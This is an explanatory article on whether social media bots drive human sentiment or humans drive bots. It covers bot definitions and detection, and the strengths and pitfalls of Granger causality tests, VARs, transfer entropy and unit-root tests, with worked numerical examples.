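# Do bots drive human sentiment on social media, or do humans drive bots? What two-way time-series tests show

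## The question and what is measured

Bots are social media accounts run by software that posts, reposts and replies automatically. They appear in online discussions of elections, wars, vaccines and share prices, and governments and platforms worry that they change what people say and feel. Researchers often study whether they do by comparing records of what bots and people posted over time to see which changes first. Most of the research concerns Twitter (X since 2023), because Twitter let researchers download posts in bulk until it ended free access that year.

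The trouble is that they tend to move together. According to *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022), which covers tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the tone of human accounts tended to be more positive after bot-like accounts had been busy. But bot-like accounts also tended to be busier after the human tone had become more positive, and particular events in the war sent the human tone up in spikes. Four different arrangements could produce a picture like that:

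- Bots lead: bots → humans
- Humans lead: humans → bots
- Feedback: bots ⇄ humans
- Shared shock: bots ← news → humans

Suppose a platform is deciding whether to delete thousands of bots during an angry political dispute. If bots drive human sentiment, deleting them changes what people post, and the platform can weigh that against the harm of deleting some real people's accounts by mistake. If humans drive the bots, perhaps because programmers told the bots to repost whatever is popular, deleting them leaves the anger unchanged. The platform might still want them gone, since their reposts inflate the counts that make a message look important, but a government that passed a bot law to calm the public would have targeted the wrong cause.

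Under feedback, people set off the bots and the bots then set off more people, so deleting the bots does some good, but it is hard to tell how much. A shared shock, in which an outside event drives both people and bots, is the worst case for a decision-maker, because deletion does nothing to the mood but will look as if it did. Anger over a news story usually fades on its own, so a platform that deletes accounts at the peak will see calm return and may take the credit.

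Real discussions probably mix all four, and the rules researchers use to interpret their results can make them even harder to tell apart. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied tweets about the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. When bot posts predicted human posts but not the reverse, they inferred that bots were directing human attention. When each predicted the other, or neither did, they concluded that bots and humans were driving the discussion together. Mutual prediction suggests feedback, but a lack of prediction in either direction could also mean that the two groups had nothing to do with each other, or that a news story reached both within the same few minutes.

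### Bots, trolls and coordinated accounts

A bot is an account that software runs, wholly or mostly, though definitions differ. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, require only that algorithms partly control the account. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, found that some academic and industry definitions require the account to imitate a human and some require bad intent. They drop both conditions and keep automation, which seems right, since the same program can spread public health notices or abuse. Older uses of the word also cause confusion. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, trace the popular claim that bots produce over half of web traffic to counts that include search-engine crawlers, which never post.

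A troll is a person paid to post under a false identity. The best-known employer is the Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government, which reportedly had hundreds of paid bloggers. In everyday speech a troll is anyone who provokes people online, paid or not, so Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer "sockpuppet" for false accounts that people run by hand.

Coordinated accounts follow a shared plan while appearing independent, and either people or software may run them. Researchers cannot see the plan, so they look for signs of it in what the accounts do. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, took 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election and compared which posts each account had retweeted. They gave less weight to very popular posts, which anyone might share, and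 classed the accounts in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated. This method does not test for automation, and the earlier studies they cite found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. It does not test for deception either, so it would count a fan club sharing the same obscure posts but miss a lone person with one fake account. Facebook's 2018 definition, which Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, centres on deception. It covers groups of pages or people "working together to mislead others" about who they are or what they are doing.

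Studies and news reports conflate the three, partly because of loose language. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that journalists covering the 2016 US election used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably, and that some Polish speakers use both words for manipulation of any sort. The accounts also overlap. A person may schedule some posts and type others, and one operation can use both staff and software. During the 2017 British election campaign, volunteers let their real profiles be used for automated posting. Examining a single account closely does not always show which kind it is. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 human accounts and found similar patterns of action in the two groups. The bots differed mainly in changing the content of their posts more.

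The mix of automated accounts and paid human trolls among the supposed bots affects which direction of influence is plausible. A script that reposts on a timetable cannot respond to the public mood, whereas a paid employee reads the news and can pick the subject that is making people angry. "Humans lead" and "shared shock" are therefore much more plausible when a good part of the supposed bots are people. The mix also matters for policy, because bills proposed in California and the US Senate in 2018 would have made platforms label bots, which does nothing about trolls who write their own posts.

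### Sorting the accounts

Before researchers can turn tweets into two time series, one for bots and one for humans, they have to decide which accounts are bots. They mostly do this in one of three ways.

The most common method is a detection tool, usually Botometer, which Yang and colleagues developed. The early versions computed over 1,000 features of an account, covering its profile, the content and timing of its posts, and its network of contacts. They fed these features to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees trained on accounts already marked as bot or human. The score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot. A score of 0.6 did not mean a 60% chance that the account was a bot, as many users assumed, because the score does not account for how rare bots are.

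*Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) sets out the remedy, the "complete automation probability" or CAP. It applies Bayes' rule to an account with score S, and Botometer assumes that 15% of all accounts are bots:

CAP = 0.15 × P(S | bot) ÷ [0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human)]

If a score is ten times as common among bots as among humans, and 15% of accounts are assumed to be bots, the CAP is 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.85), or about 64%. If half of all accounts were bots, the same score would give 91%. The CAP therefore depends on the assumed share of bots, and *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) adds that moving the cut-off score is equivalent to changing that assumption. Yang and colleagues themselves advise against picking one cut-off and calling every account above it a bot. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine*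 avoids a cut-off by weighting the tone of each post by one minus the CAP, so a post from a likely bot counts for little in the human series.

Other researchers write activity rules. Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, studied tweets about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. They flagged an account on any day when it met at least one of four conditions:

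- it reached ten tweets in the day;
- it posted at least five times between midnight and six in the morning;
- it posted identical text three or more times;
- it was new, dating from after the campaign had got going, and its daily average was unusually high.

An account counted as a bot if it was flagged on more than half of its days in the data. Such rules are easy to check and repeat, but they also flag people who post heavily day and night, and they miss bots that post only twice a day.

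The remaining source of labels is the platform. In October 2018 Twitter opened a public archive of accounts it attributed to state-linked operations, and it suspends many others. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) uses such labels to compare Internet Research Agency accounts and suspended accounts with groups of Trump and Clinton supporters. These labels show who ran an account, or that the platform objected to it, but not whether software wrote the posts, so a study that relies on them is testing a mixture of trolls and bots.

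### How many bots there are

Estimates of the share of accounts that are bots run from under 1% to nearly half. The most quoted figure is 9% to 15% of active English-speaking accounts, from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), which is also the source of the 15% in the CAP formula. Other counts cover narrower groups. *The Botization of Science?* (2023) covers accounts that tweet about scientific papers, and *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) uses a sample from the pandemic discussion. Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues had four students label accounts by hand for *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017).

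| Source | Accounts counted | What made an account a bot | Bots as share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Botization of Science?* | Accounts tweeting about scientific papers | Automated behaviour | 0.23% |
| Gorodnichenko and colleagues | Accounts tweeting about Brexit, May to July 2016 | Activity rules | 0.24% |
| *Experts and authorities receive disproportionate attention on Twitter during the COVID-19 crisis* | Sample of 5,000 accounts | CAP cut-off of 0.25 | 3.3% |
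| *Online Human-Bot Interactions* | Active English-speaking accounts | Classifiers trained on labelled accounts | 9–15% |
| Ng and Carley | About 200 million users across seven events | BotHunter, another detection tool | About 20% on average, 43% for US elections |
| Gilani and colleagues | 3,535 accounts chosen by number of followers | Any consistent automation | 43% |
| Li and colleagues | 93,499 accounts tweeting about Extinction Rebellion | CAP of at least 0.65, plus the researchers' own classifiers | 48% |

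Some of the spread comes from how studies define a bot. Gilani and colleagues counted any account that consistently used automation, a definition that includes CNN and the BBC. They also chose accounts by popularity, so their 43% is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole. Activity rules give lower shares of accounts because they flag only the heaviest posters, which is why the 0.24% of accounts they flagged produced 12.4% of the Brexit tweets.

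Under the CAP formula, a cut-off of 0.25 counts an account as a bot if its score is at least about twice as common among bots as among humans, while 0.65 requires a score more than ten times as common. Yet the loose cut-off found 3.3% bots in the pandemic sample and the strict one found 48% among accounts tweeting about climate protests, so the cut-off alone cannot explain the gap. Some of the gap may be real, because bots gather around political disputes, and some may come from the tool mistaking very active campaigners for bots. Outsiders cannot settle this because, according to *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), a fair count would require complete access to the platform's internal database.

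In the two-series method, "bot activity" means different things in different studies. It is the output of a few very active accounts in the Brexit data, but of nearly half the accounts in the Extinction Rebellion data. A finding that bots lead in one dataset is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Scoring and counting the posts

Volume is the number of posts in a time interval, which can be counted from timestamps alone. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a post, which researchers usually score with two free software packages, VADER and TextBlob. VADER starts from a list of words that people have rated for tone and adjusts the total for features such as negation, capital letters and exclamation marks, so researchers give it the raw text. TextBlob splits a tweet into words, discards function words such as "the" and "which", scores the rest, mostly on adjectives and modifiers,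 and averages the scores. Both packages give each post a number from −1 to +1. Neither reliably detects sarcasm.

The researcher then divides time into equal slices, five minutes long for Li and colleagues and ten for Gorodnichenko and colleagues. For each slice, the researcher counts the posts and averages their tone, separately for bots and humans. Between 14:00 and 14:05, for example, bots might post 120 times with an average tone of −0.12 and humans 90 times with an average of −0.05. This gives a volume series and a tone series for each group, which the tests use.

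Two studies of "sentiment" may measure different things. Li and colleagues averaged the tone in each time slice. Gorodnichenko and colleagues classified each tweet only as positive, negative or neutral and counted the tweets in each category. Their daily counts for all three categories rose and fell together, so a jump in negative human tweets could simply mean that people were tweeting more overall.

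### Three outcomes called influence

When researchers write that bots influence humans, they may mean that people posted more, changed their tone, or changed their opinion or their vote. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

Li and colleagues measured the activity and tone of human users who had replied to bots, and estimated how much each user supported the protests. These users' tone became more negative than that of similar users who had not replied to bots. Their activity rose or fell depending on the type of bot, and their support for the protests did not detectably change. Someone who supports the protests can easily have a negative tone. For example, a campaigner who calls the government's climate record disgusting gets a strongly negative score while fully supporting the protest. The support estimates came from applying a language model to users' tweets,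 so they also reflect only what people chose to say in public.

Tweet sentiment is even further removed from votes. Britain had an estimated 15.8 million Twitter users in 2016, and about 33.5 million people voted in the referendum, so more than half of the voters could not have appeared in the Brexit tweets.

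## How a two-way time-series test works

With one series for bots and one for humans, a researcher can check which leads by trying to forecast each from the other. The economist Clive Granger gave this idea its usual form in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), which counts series A as a cause of series B if A's past improves the forecast of B beyond what B's own past already gives. The test includes B's own past because an angry discussion tends to stay angry for a while. Busy bots at two o'clock may be followed by angry people at five past two simply because people were already angry at two.

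### Building the test

Suppose a researcher divides a day of tweets into 288 five-minute intervals and records the average human tone H and the number of bot posts B in each. The researcher first forecasts human tone from its own past alone. With six lags, meaning the previous half hour, the model is:

Hₜ = a₀ + a₁Hₜ₋₁ + … + a₆Hₜ₋₆ + error

The first six intervals of the day lack a full half hour of history, which leaves 282 usable rows. Software picks the values of a₀ to a₆ that minimize the sum of the squared errors across those rows. Suppose this sum is 1,000. It is called the unexplained sum of squares, and it measures the variation in human tone that cannot be forecast from its own past.

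The researcher then adds the past of the bots:

Hₜ = a₀ + a₁Hₜ₋₁ + … + a₆Hₜ₋₆ + b₁Bₜ₋₁ + … + b₆Bₜ₋₆ + error

The software estimates the model again with 13 parameters: a constant, six for past human tone and six for past bot activity. Suppose the unexplained sum of squares falls to 900.

The fall alone proves little, because extra predictors always soak up some variation, even if they are useless. Six columns of random numbers would have lowered the total by about 22. The F-test compares the actual fall with what useless predictors would achieve:

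F = [(1,000 − 900) ÷ 6] ÷ [900 ÷ (282 − 13)] = 16.67 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 4.98

The top of the fraction is the fall per added bot term, and the bottom is roughly the fall a useless term would produce. If past bot activity did not help predict human tone, F would usually be near 1 and pass 2.13 only 5% of the time. It would reach 4.98 about seven times in 100,000. The researcher therefore rejects the idea that past bot activity adds nothing, and writes that bot activity "Granger-causes" human tone.

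The researcher then swaps the roles, forecasting bot activity from its own past, adding the past of human tone, and comparing the two models. If the unexplained sum of squares fell only from 1,000 to 985, F would be about 0.68, and there would be no evidence that human tone leads bot activity. The second test has its own coefficients, so a strong result in one direction does not rule out a strong result in the other.

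### The four possible results

| Which past helps the forecast | What a researcher may conclude | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bots' only | Bot activity tends to change before human tone does | Bots react to the same news faster than people |
| Humans' only | Human tone tends to change before bot activity does | People react to the same news faster than bots |
| Both | Each series carries early information about the other | A news story that unfolds over several intervals and moves both |
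| Neither | The data contain no detectable lead in either direction | Influence that takes effect within five minutes or after half an hour |

Studies often claim more than the middle column supports. *Bibliometric Analysis of Granger Causality Studies* (Lam, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Cai and colleagues on public health information in China, in which bot sentiment and human sentiment each predicted the other. Cai and colleagues recommended that emergency managers control some of the bots and act as opinion leaders to guide people's feelings. That advice assumes that bots influence people, but health news that shifted the sentiment of both groups over several hours would give the same test result.

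"Neither" is the easiest of the four results to over-interpret, because the test can miss a real influence, for example when the measurements are noisy. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, simulated a chain of five series in which each one drove the next, then added random measurement error. The Granger test found all of the true links in the clean data and 38% of them with the heaviest error. Bot labels and sentiment scores are both noisy, so a null result on tweets is weaker evidence of no influence than it looks.

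Sorting results into four boxes also exaggerates small differences. Suppose past bot activity reduces the unexplained variation in human tone by 4.7%, and past human tone reduces the unexplained variation in bot activity by 4.3%. With 282 rows, the p-values (the chances of a reduction at least that large if the added past values didn't help prediction) are about 0.042 and 0.064. Under the usual 5% threshold the result is "bots only", although the two reductions are almost equal. To claim that bots lead more than humans do, a researcher has to compare the sizes of the two reductions directly.

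### Significance and size

In the worked example, the evidence that past bot activity improves the forecast of human tone is very strong, but the improvement is modest. Past bot activity explained a tenth of the variation that human tone's own past left unexplained. If human tone's own past had explained half of the total variation, bot activity would explain another 5% of the total.

The F-statistic rises with both the improvement in prediction and the length of the sample. With ten days of data, if bots again cut the unexplained variation by a tenth, F would be about 53. A cut of less than half a percent would then pass the 5% significance threshold, whereas a single day of data requires a cut of about 4.5%. Long runs of short intervals can make almost any lead "highly significant", so a tiny p-value is little evidence that the lead is large enough to matter.

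The economist John Geweke proposed a measure that does not grow with the sample size, the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances. In the example it is ln(1,000 ÷ 900), or about 0.105, and it would be about the same with ten days of data. A value of zero means that past values of the other series do not improve the prediction.

This measure has a bias of its own, which runs the other way. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, compared it with how strongly one series actually responds when the other fluctuates. They worked with a simple system in which the influence runs one way and takes one interval, and used a close relative of Geweke's measure, the proportional rise in forecast error when the source is left out. They found that:

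Granger size = actual response × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two series in the same interval. If bot activity and human tone had a correlation of 0.8, the Granger size would be only 36% of the actual response. Because the two are correlated, past human tone captures part of the bots' effect when the researcher leaves the bots out of the model, so the bots seem to add less than they do. Adding more series to the model can only widen the gap. In brain scans of ten people, the Granger size was 39% below the response when the model included only the receiving region's past, and 73% below when it also included all the other regions.

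Bot and human sentiment move together, so a small Granger effect size does not prove that the influence is small. Dividing by 1 − ρ² gives a larger estimate, but that estimate is reliable only if the model includes everything that matters. If news drives both series, their high correlation comes from the news.

Another check is to forecast data that wasn't used to fit the model. The F-test measures how well a model fits the same intervals used to estimate it, and a model can fit those well by chance. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied a similar question, whether advertising drives consumer spending or spending drives advertising, and preferred to judge by forecasts outside the original sample. For tweets, this would mean estimating the models with and without bots on the first week, forecasting the second, and checking whether the model that includes bots has smaller errors.

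### From "who leads" to "how much follows"

Economists lost faith in simple Granger tests over a similar dispute. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes the econometricians Kilian and Lütkepohl's account of it. Early tests seemed to show that the money supply leads national income, but the result weakened when researchers added more variables, and it changed with the method of removing trends. Macroeconomists then turned to studying how income responds to an unexpected change in the money supply.

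The tool for this is the vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts every series from the past of all the series. With two series it consists of the larger models from the two Granger tests, side by side. A version with one lag might look like this, with both series in comparable units:

Hₜ = 0.5Hₜ₋₁ + 0.2Bₜ₋₁ + error

Bₜ = 0.1Hₜ₋₁ + 0.6Bₜ₋₁ + error

An impulse response is the path that follows a one-off jump in one of the series. Suppose bot activity jumps by one unit and human tone does not move in that interval. Human tone then rises by 0.2 in the next interval. One interval later, it is 0.22 above its starting level, since part of the first rise persists (0.5 × 0.2) and the bots are still busier than usual (0.2 × 0.6). The effect then fades to 0.19 and 0.14. Added up over all later intervals, the response is 1.11, more than five times the coefficient of 0.2 alone. Impulse responses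 are useful because they include indirect effects, such as people staying in a mood and bots reacting to people who reacted to bots.

The calculation assumes stable series, so researchers first take differences of series that trend or wander, or use a vector error correction model. Gorodnichenko and colleagues estimate their impulse responses with local projections, which use a separate regression for each step ahead.

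### Movement within the same interval

The calculation above assumes that human tone stays still in the interval when bot tone jumps, which is rarely true in real data. A bot can repost a message within seconds, and people can answer within a minute, so much of the interaction happens within a single five-minute interval. The VAR uses only past values as predictors, so this interaction ends up in the error terms. The errors of the two equations then rise and fall together, and we can't tell from the data which one moved the other.

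The usual way out is to put the series in an order, a method that statisticians call Cholesky identification. A jump in the series at the top can move everything below it at once, while a jump lower down reaches the series above only from the next interval. Suppose, in the VAR above, that a one-unit surprise in either series typically comes with a half-unit surprise in the other. The total responses are then:

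| Assumed order | Human response to a bot jump | Bot response to a human jump |
|---|---|---|
| Bots first | 2.22 | 0.56 |
| Humans first | 1.11 | 1.94 |

The tweets and the coefficients are the same in both rows, so the order alone determines which group looks more influential, which is the question the study set out to answer. The bots look four times as influential as the humans when bots come first, but the humans look more influential when humans come first.

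Granger described a version of this problem in 1969. He pointed out that a researcher can always arrange a model with same-interval effects into a chain, but that there is more than one way to do it, so the chain has a "spurious" causal look. *Structural vector autoregression models*, a guide from the makers of the statistics package Stata, describes the order of the variables as a statement of belief about how the system works. In its example, economists may place interest rates last if they think monetary policy affects inflation and unemployment only after a delay. They can defend that belief because firms take time to change prices and hire people. Any order for bots and humans on Twitter is much harder to defend, because either side can react within seconds. A careful study would report results for both orders and claim only the findings that hold in both.

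Shorter intervals also help. Granger suggested that much apparently instantaneous causation would disappear if people recorded data more often, because a one-minute delay doesn't show up in hourly data. But very short intervals contain few posts, so the average tone is noisy.

The Granger test uses only past values, so it does not depend on the order of the variables. The order becomes a problem when a researcher estimates the size of an effect or compares the effects of bots and humans.

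### Transfer entropy

Granger tests and VARs detect linear relations, in which twice as much extra bot activity goes with twice the change in tone. If bot activity makes the tone of a discussion sometimes much more positive and sometimes much more negative, but leaves the average unchanged, a linear test would miss the link.

Transfer entropy can detect such a link because it compares whole probability distributions. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000. In Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* the formula, written here for bots and humans with one lag each, is:

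T(B→H) = Σ p(hₜ₊₁, hₜ, bₜ) × log₂ [ p(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, bₜ) ÷ p(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ) ]

Each h is a state of human tone, such as "negative" or "positive", and each b is a state of bot activity, such as "busy" or "quiet". The sum runs over every combination of states. In the square brackets, the numerator is the probability of the next human state given the present states of both groups, and the denominator is its probability given the present human state alone. If bot activity adds no information about the next human state, the two probabilities are equal, so the logarithm and the transfer entropy are both zero.

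Suppose that, given only the present human tone, the next interval is equally likely to be positive or negative. After busy bots, the chance of a negative interval is 70%, and after quiet bots it is 30%. The transfer entropy is then 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.12 bits. Predicting the next interval with certainty would require one bit, so bot activity provides about an eighth of the information needed. As with the Granger test, the researcher repeats the calculation with the roles of bots and humans swapped.

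Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that when all the series follow bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions, Geweke's measure is exactly twice the transfer entropy in natural-log units. The 0.105 in the worked example therefore corresponds to a transfer entropy of 0.053 in natural-log units, or 0.076 bits. Transfer entropy adds nothing to the simpler test for Gaussian data, but it can add something for post counts, which stay low for long stretches and then burst.

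Transfer entropy needs a great deal of data. With three states of tone (negative, neutral, positive), three levels of bot activity and six lags of each, a researcher would have to estimate the probabilities of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations, but a day of five-minute intervals provides only 282 rows. Researchers therefore use one or two lags and few states, or smoother ways of estimating the probabilities, and the result can depend on these choices. Barnett and colleagues warn that the simplest method, which sorts the values into boxes and counts them, often fails to converge on the correct figure. They also knew of no general formula for the significance of a transfer entropy, so researchers commonly shuffle the bot series many times and check how often the shuffled data give a value as high as the original.

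*Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy can credit one series with information that is not in that series alone, so the measure should not be read as something travelling from bots to humans, despite its name. For example, bots might be followed by a change of tone only when the discussion is already heated. The information about what comes next then lies in the combination of bot activity and a heated discussion, and it makes little sense to say that it flowed from the bots.

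One of Schreiber's own examples used the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. More information seemed to pass from heart to breath than the other way, but he too cautioned that both could be responding to a common external trigger. His formula can account for such a trigger if the researcher has measured it, by adding it to the conditions in both probabilities, but it cannot account for an unmeasured one.

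### How many lags, and how many tests

Both methods require the researcher to choose how many past intervals, or lags, to include. A model with six five-minute lags covers only half an hour, so it cannot detect the effect of a bot's post that people read over lunch and complain about after work. If the model includes too few lags of the humans' own past, past bot activity may seem to improve the prediction only because it correlates with the human history the model omits.

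Adding lags also has a drawback, because each one adds two parameters to each equation in a two-series model. A six-week campaign recorded daily gives 42 rows. With six lags, 36 are usable, and estimating 13 parameters leaves only 23 degrees of freedom, the spare rows the test uses to estimate noise.

Most researchers choose the number of lags that scores best on an information criterion, such as the well-known Akaike or Bayesian one, which rewards a model for fitting well and penalises it for each parameter. Bruns and Stern, in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, simulated this process and found that in small to moderate samples these criteria tend to choose too many lags, which tends to produce false positives. EViews' *Granger Causality*, the guide to another statistics package, nevertheless advises more lags over fewer, on the reasoning that the theory concerns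 all past information. Both can be right, because extra lags do little harm when the sample is a month of five-minute data but a lot when it is a month of daily data.

The formulas also select the model that forecasts best overall, while the researcher wants to know whether one group of terms belongs in it. *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, by Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues, develops selection methods specifically for the Granger test. A simpler safeguard is to run the test at many lag lengths and publish all the results. The R package in *grangersearch* (2026) does this automatically and plots how the p-value changes. If bots lead at four, six, eight and twelve lags, the choice of lag length hardly matters, but a lead that appears only at seven is probably an accident.

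Trying many lag lengths and reporting the best one raises the chance of a false alarm, as does running many tests of any kind. A researcher with four types of bot, two measures of human behaviour (volume and tone) and two directions has 16 tests to run. If nothing influenced anything, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 56%. Studies of bots are prone to this problem because their data can easily be divided into many categories. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine*, for instance, tests several types of bot against many categories of words.

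The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 16 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.05 ÷ 16, or about 0.003. The worked example passes with a p-value of 0.00007, but the "bots only" case with nearly equal directions fails with 0.042. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do when bot volume and bot tone come from the same posts, so some real effects will fail it. It also works only if the researcher counts every test, including unreported ones.

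### What Granger meant by "cause"

Granger first defined one series as causing another if leaving it out makes forecasts of the other worse, even when the forecaster has all the other information in the universe. He called the need for all that information "completely unreal" and replaced it with whatever set of series the researcher has chosen. He also considered only linear forecasts and judged them by the variance of their errors. In his paper, "causality" is therefore short for "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D", where D is the chosen set. A headline that says bots cause anger leaves out most of these restrictions.

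He gave an example of how the choice of series can mislead, and it also applies to social media. Suppose an unrecorded series, such as breaking news, drives both bot activity and human tone. Bots react in the same interval, and humans react one interval later. The bots have no effect on anyone, but in a dataset of only bots and humans, bots Granger-cause humans, because past bot activity reflects news that people are about to react to. If the news is unpredictable and varies as much as the random noise in each series, bot activity removes a quarter of the unexplained variation in human tone. That is a larger share than in the worked example, and over a day of five-minute intervals it gives an F of about 15.

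A missing series can also sit between bots and humans. Elvira uses signals from the body to distinguish this case from a hidden common cause. Breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so a researcher who records only those two may find a link between them that would vanish if breathing were included. In a chain, where one process acts on another through an unrecorded middle step, the influence is real but indirect. For example, if bots fool journalists whose articles then anger the public, deleting the bots would help, but it would not help if the bots merely react to the news before the public does. A Granger test on bots and humans can give the same result in both situations. According to Elvira, some newer methods can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they cannot recover the hidden series.

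The definition can also miss influence. Granger noted that if a series is perfectly predictable from its own past, nothing else can count as its cause under his definition, and conceded that this may seem contrary to common sense. Human anger could come close to this. If a network of bots posts the same abuse every hour on the hour, and people get angrier at five past, the anger soon has an hourly rhythm of its own. With enough lags, past human tone predicts that rhythm, so adding the bots' posts doesn't improve the forecast. The test then finds no effect from the bots, even though they cause all of the hourly anger.

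## Trends, daily cycles and news that moves both series

The worked examples so far used stationary series, whose average, variability and lag structure stay the same over time. Real posting records often aren't stationary. Anger can build over a six-week campaign, posting volume rises every morning and falls every night, and a big news story can set off bots and people together. Any of these can make one group appear to lead the other even when neither influences the other.

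### Why unrelated series pass as related

A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. If the tone of a discussion behaved this way, it would have no normal level to return to, and a negative shift on Monday would still affect Friday's figures. Economists say such a series has a "unit root".

Two unrelated random walks usually look related. Over any given stretch, each tends to finish well above or below where it started, so the two mostly move in the same direction or in opposite directions, and a statistical test counts either as a relationship. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The standard test at the 5% level found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. With five unrelated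 walks as predictors, the false alarm rate rose to 96%, and the predictors appeared to explain 59% of the variation on average.

The standard formula for uncertainty treats each value as independent evidence, but neighbouring values of a random walk are almost the same, so 50 of them contain about as much information as a handful of independent ones. In the simulations, the formula understated the uncertainty by a factor of 5.6. Keeping false alarms at 5% would have required a t-statistic of 11.2 instead of the usual value of about 2.

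More data makes spurious regression worse, as Giles (2015) shows in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions*. *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series* (Granger, Hyung and Jeon, 1998) found false relationships between independent random walks 77% of the time with 100 values and 98% of the time with 10,000. A month of five-minute tweet data has 8,640 values. The paper also found false relationships between series that return slowly to their usual level. If three-quarters of a disturbance carries over to the next interval, about 30% of unrelated pairs test as related, and if nine-tenths carries over, about half do, whatever the sample size.

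Their remedy for the slow but stationary case is to add past values to the model. The Granger test already does this, so it is much safer than a plain correlation between bot and human series. It is not safe when the series have unit roots, because the test statistic may then no longer follow the standard tables. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, worked out when the tables still apply. This depends on how many series have unit roots and how those series move together in the long run, which researchers seldom know. Estima, the company behind the statistics package RATS, notes that the effect on the test could be fairly minor, but that its size is unknown.

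### Testing for wandering

The most common check is the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test. It regresses the change in a series on the series' previous level:

ΔHₜ = a + γHₜ₋₁ + c₁ΔHₜ₋₁ + … + error

The symbol Δ means "change since the previous interval", and the lagged changes account for short-run patterns. If γ is zero, the current level doesn't help predict the next change, so the series wanders. If γ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The null hypothesis is that γ is zero, and it is rejected only on strong evidence.

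This null hypothesis makes slow decay hard to detect. If 2% of any unusual anger fades every five minutes, half of it is gone within three hours. The series is stationary by any practical standard, but an ADF test on a single day of data would usually fail to distinguish it from a random walk. Kagalwala (2022), in *kpsstest*, describes this weakness as common to the standard unit-root tests. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, suspected that it explained why economists had found unit roots in almost every series they tested. The KPSS test, which they helped develop, makes stationarity the null hypothesis instead. It treats the series as a stable part plus a random walk, and assumes that the random walk has zero variance unless the data provide evidence against this.

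Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, ran simulations of the two kinds of test together, and the results suggest that using both may reduce wrong conclusions. There are four possible outcomes:

| ADF test | KPSS test | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject stationarity | The series is stationary |
| Does not reject a unit root | Rejects stationarity | The series wanders |
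| Does not reject | Does not reject | The data are too few to tell |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither description fits, perhaps because the level jumped |

Jumps are common on social media, where an operator can switch on a thousand accounts overnight. Giles (2011) warns in *Testing for Granger Causality* that when a short series contains a jump, the ADF test tends to find a unit root that isn't there.

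The Johansen test estimates how many stable relationships link a group of series. Suppose some bots reply to every second post that uses a hashtag. Human volume may wander anywhere, but bot volume will follow at about half its level. The two series are then cointegrated, because each wanders but a fixed combination of them, human posts minus twice the bot posts, does not. The number of such combinations is called the "rank". The test starts with the hypothesis that the rank is zero and moves to a higher rank only if the data reject it. Clarke and Mirza, in *Some Finite Sample Results on Testing for Granger Noncausality*, surveyed 218 applied studies and found that Johansen's method accounted for 47% of the cointegration tests in them.

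### Differencing and detrending

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous interval. If human tone is −0.05, −0.06, −0.04, the differenced series is −0.01, +0.02. The differences of a random walk are its random steps, which do not wander, so the usual tests work again. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one predictor, differencing cut the false alarm rate from 76% to 8%. In their example with real data from postwar Britain, two economic series explained 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its changes.

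Differencing sentiment data can leave mostly noise, because the average tone of a few dozen tweets is imprecise. Suppose single tweets have a standard deviation of 0.4, each five-minute interval contains 90 human tweets, and the underlying mood moves by about 0.01 from one interval to the next. The average then has a sampling error of about 0.04, four times the real movement. Each difference contains the errors from both intervals, so about 97% of the variance in the differenced series is noise. A test on that series could easily miss a real influence of bots on mood.

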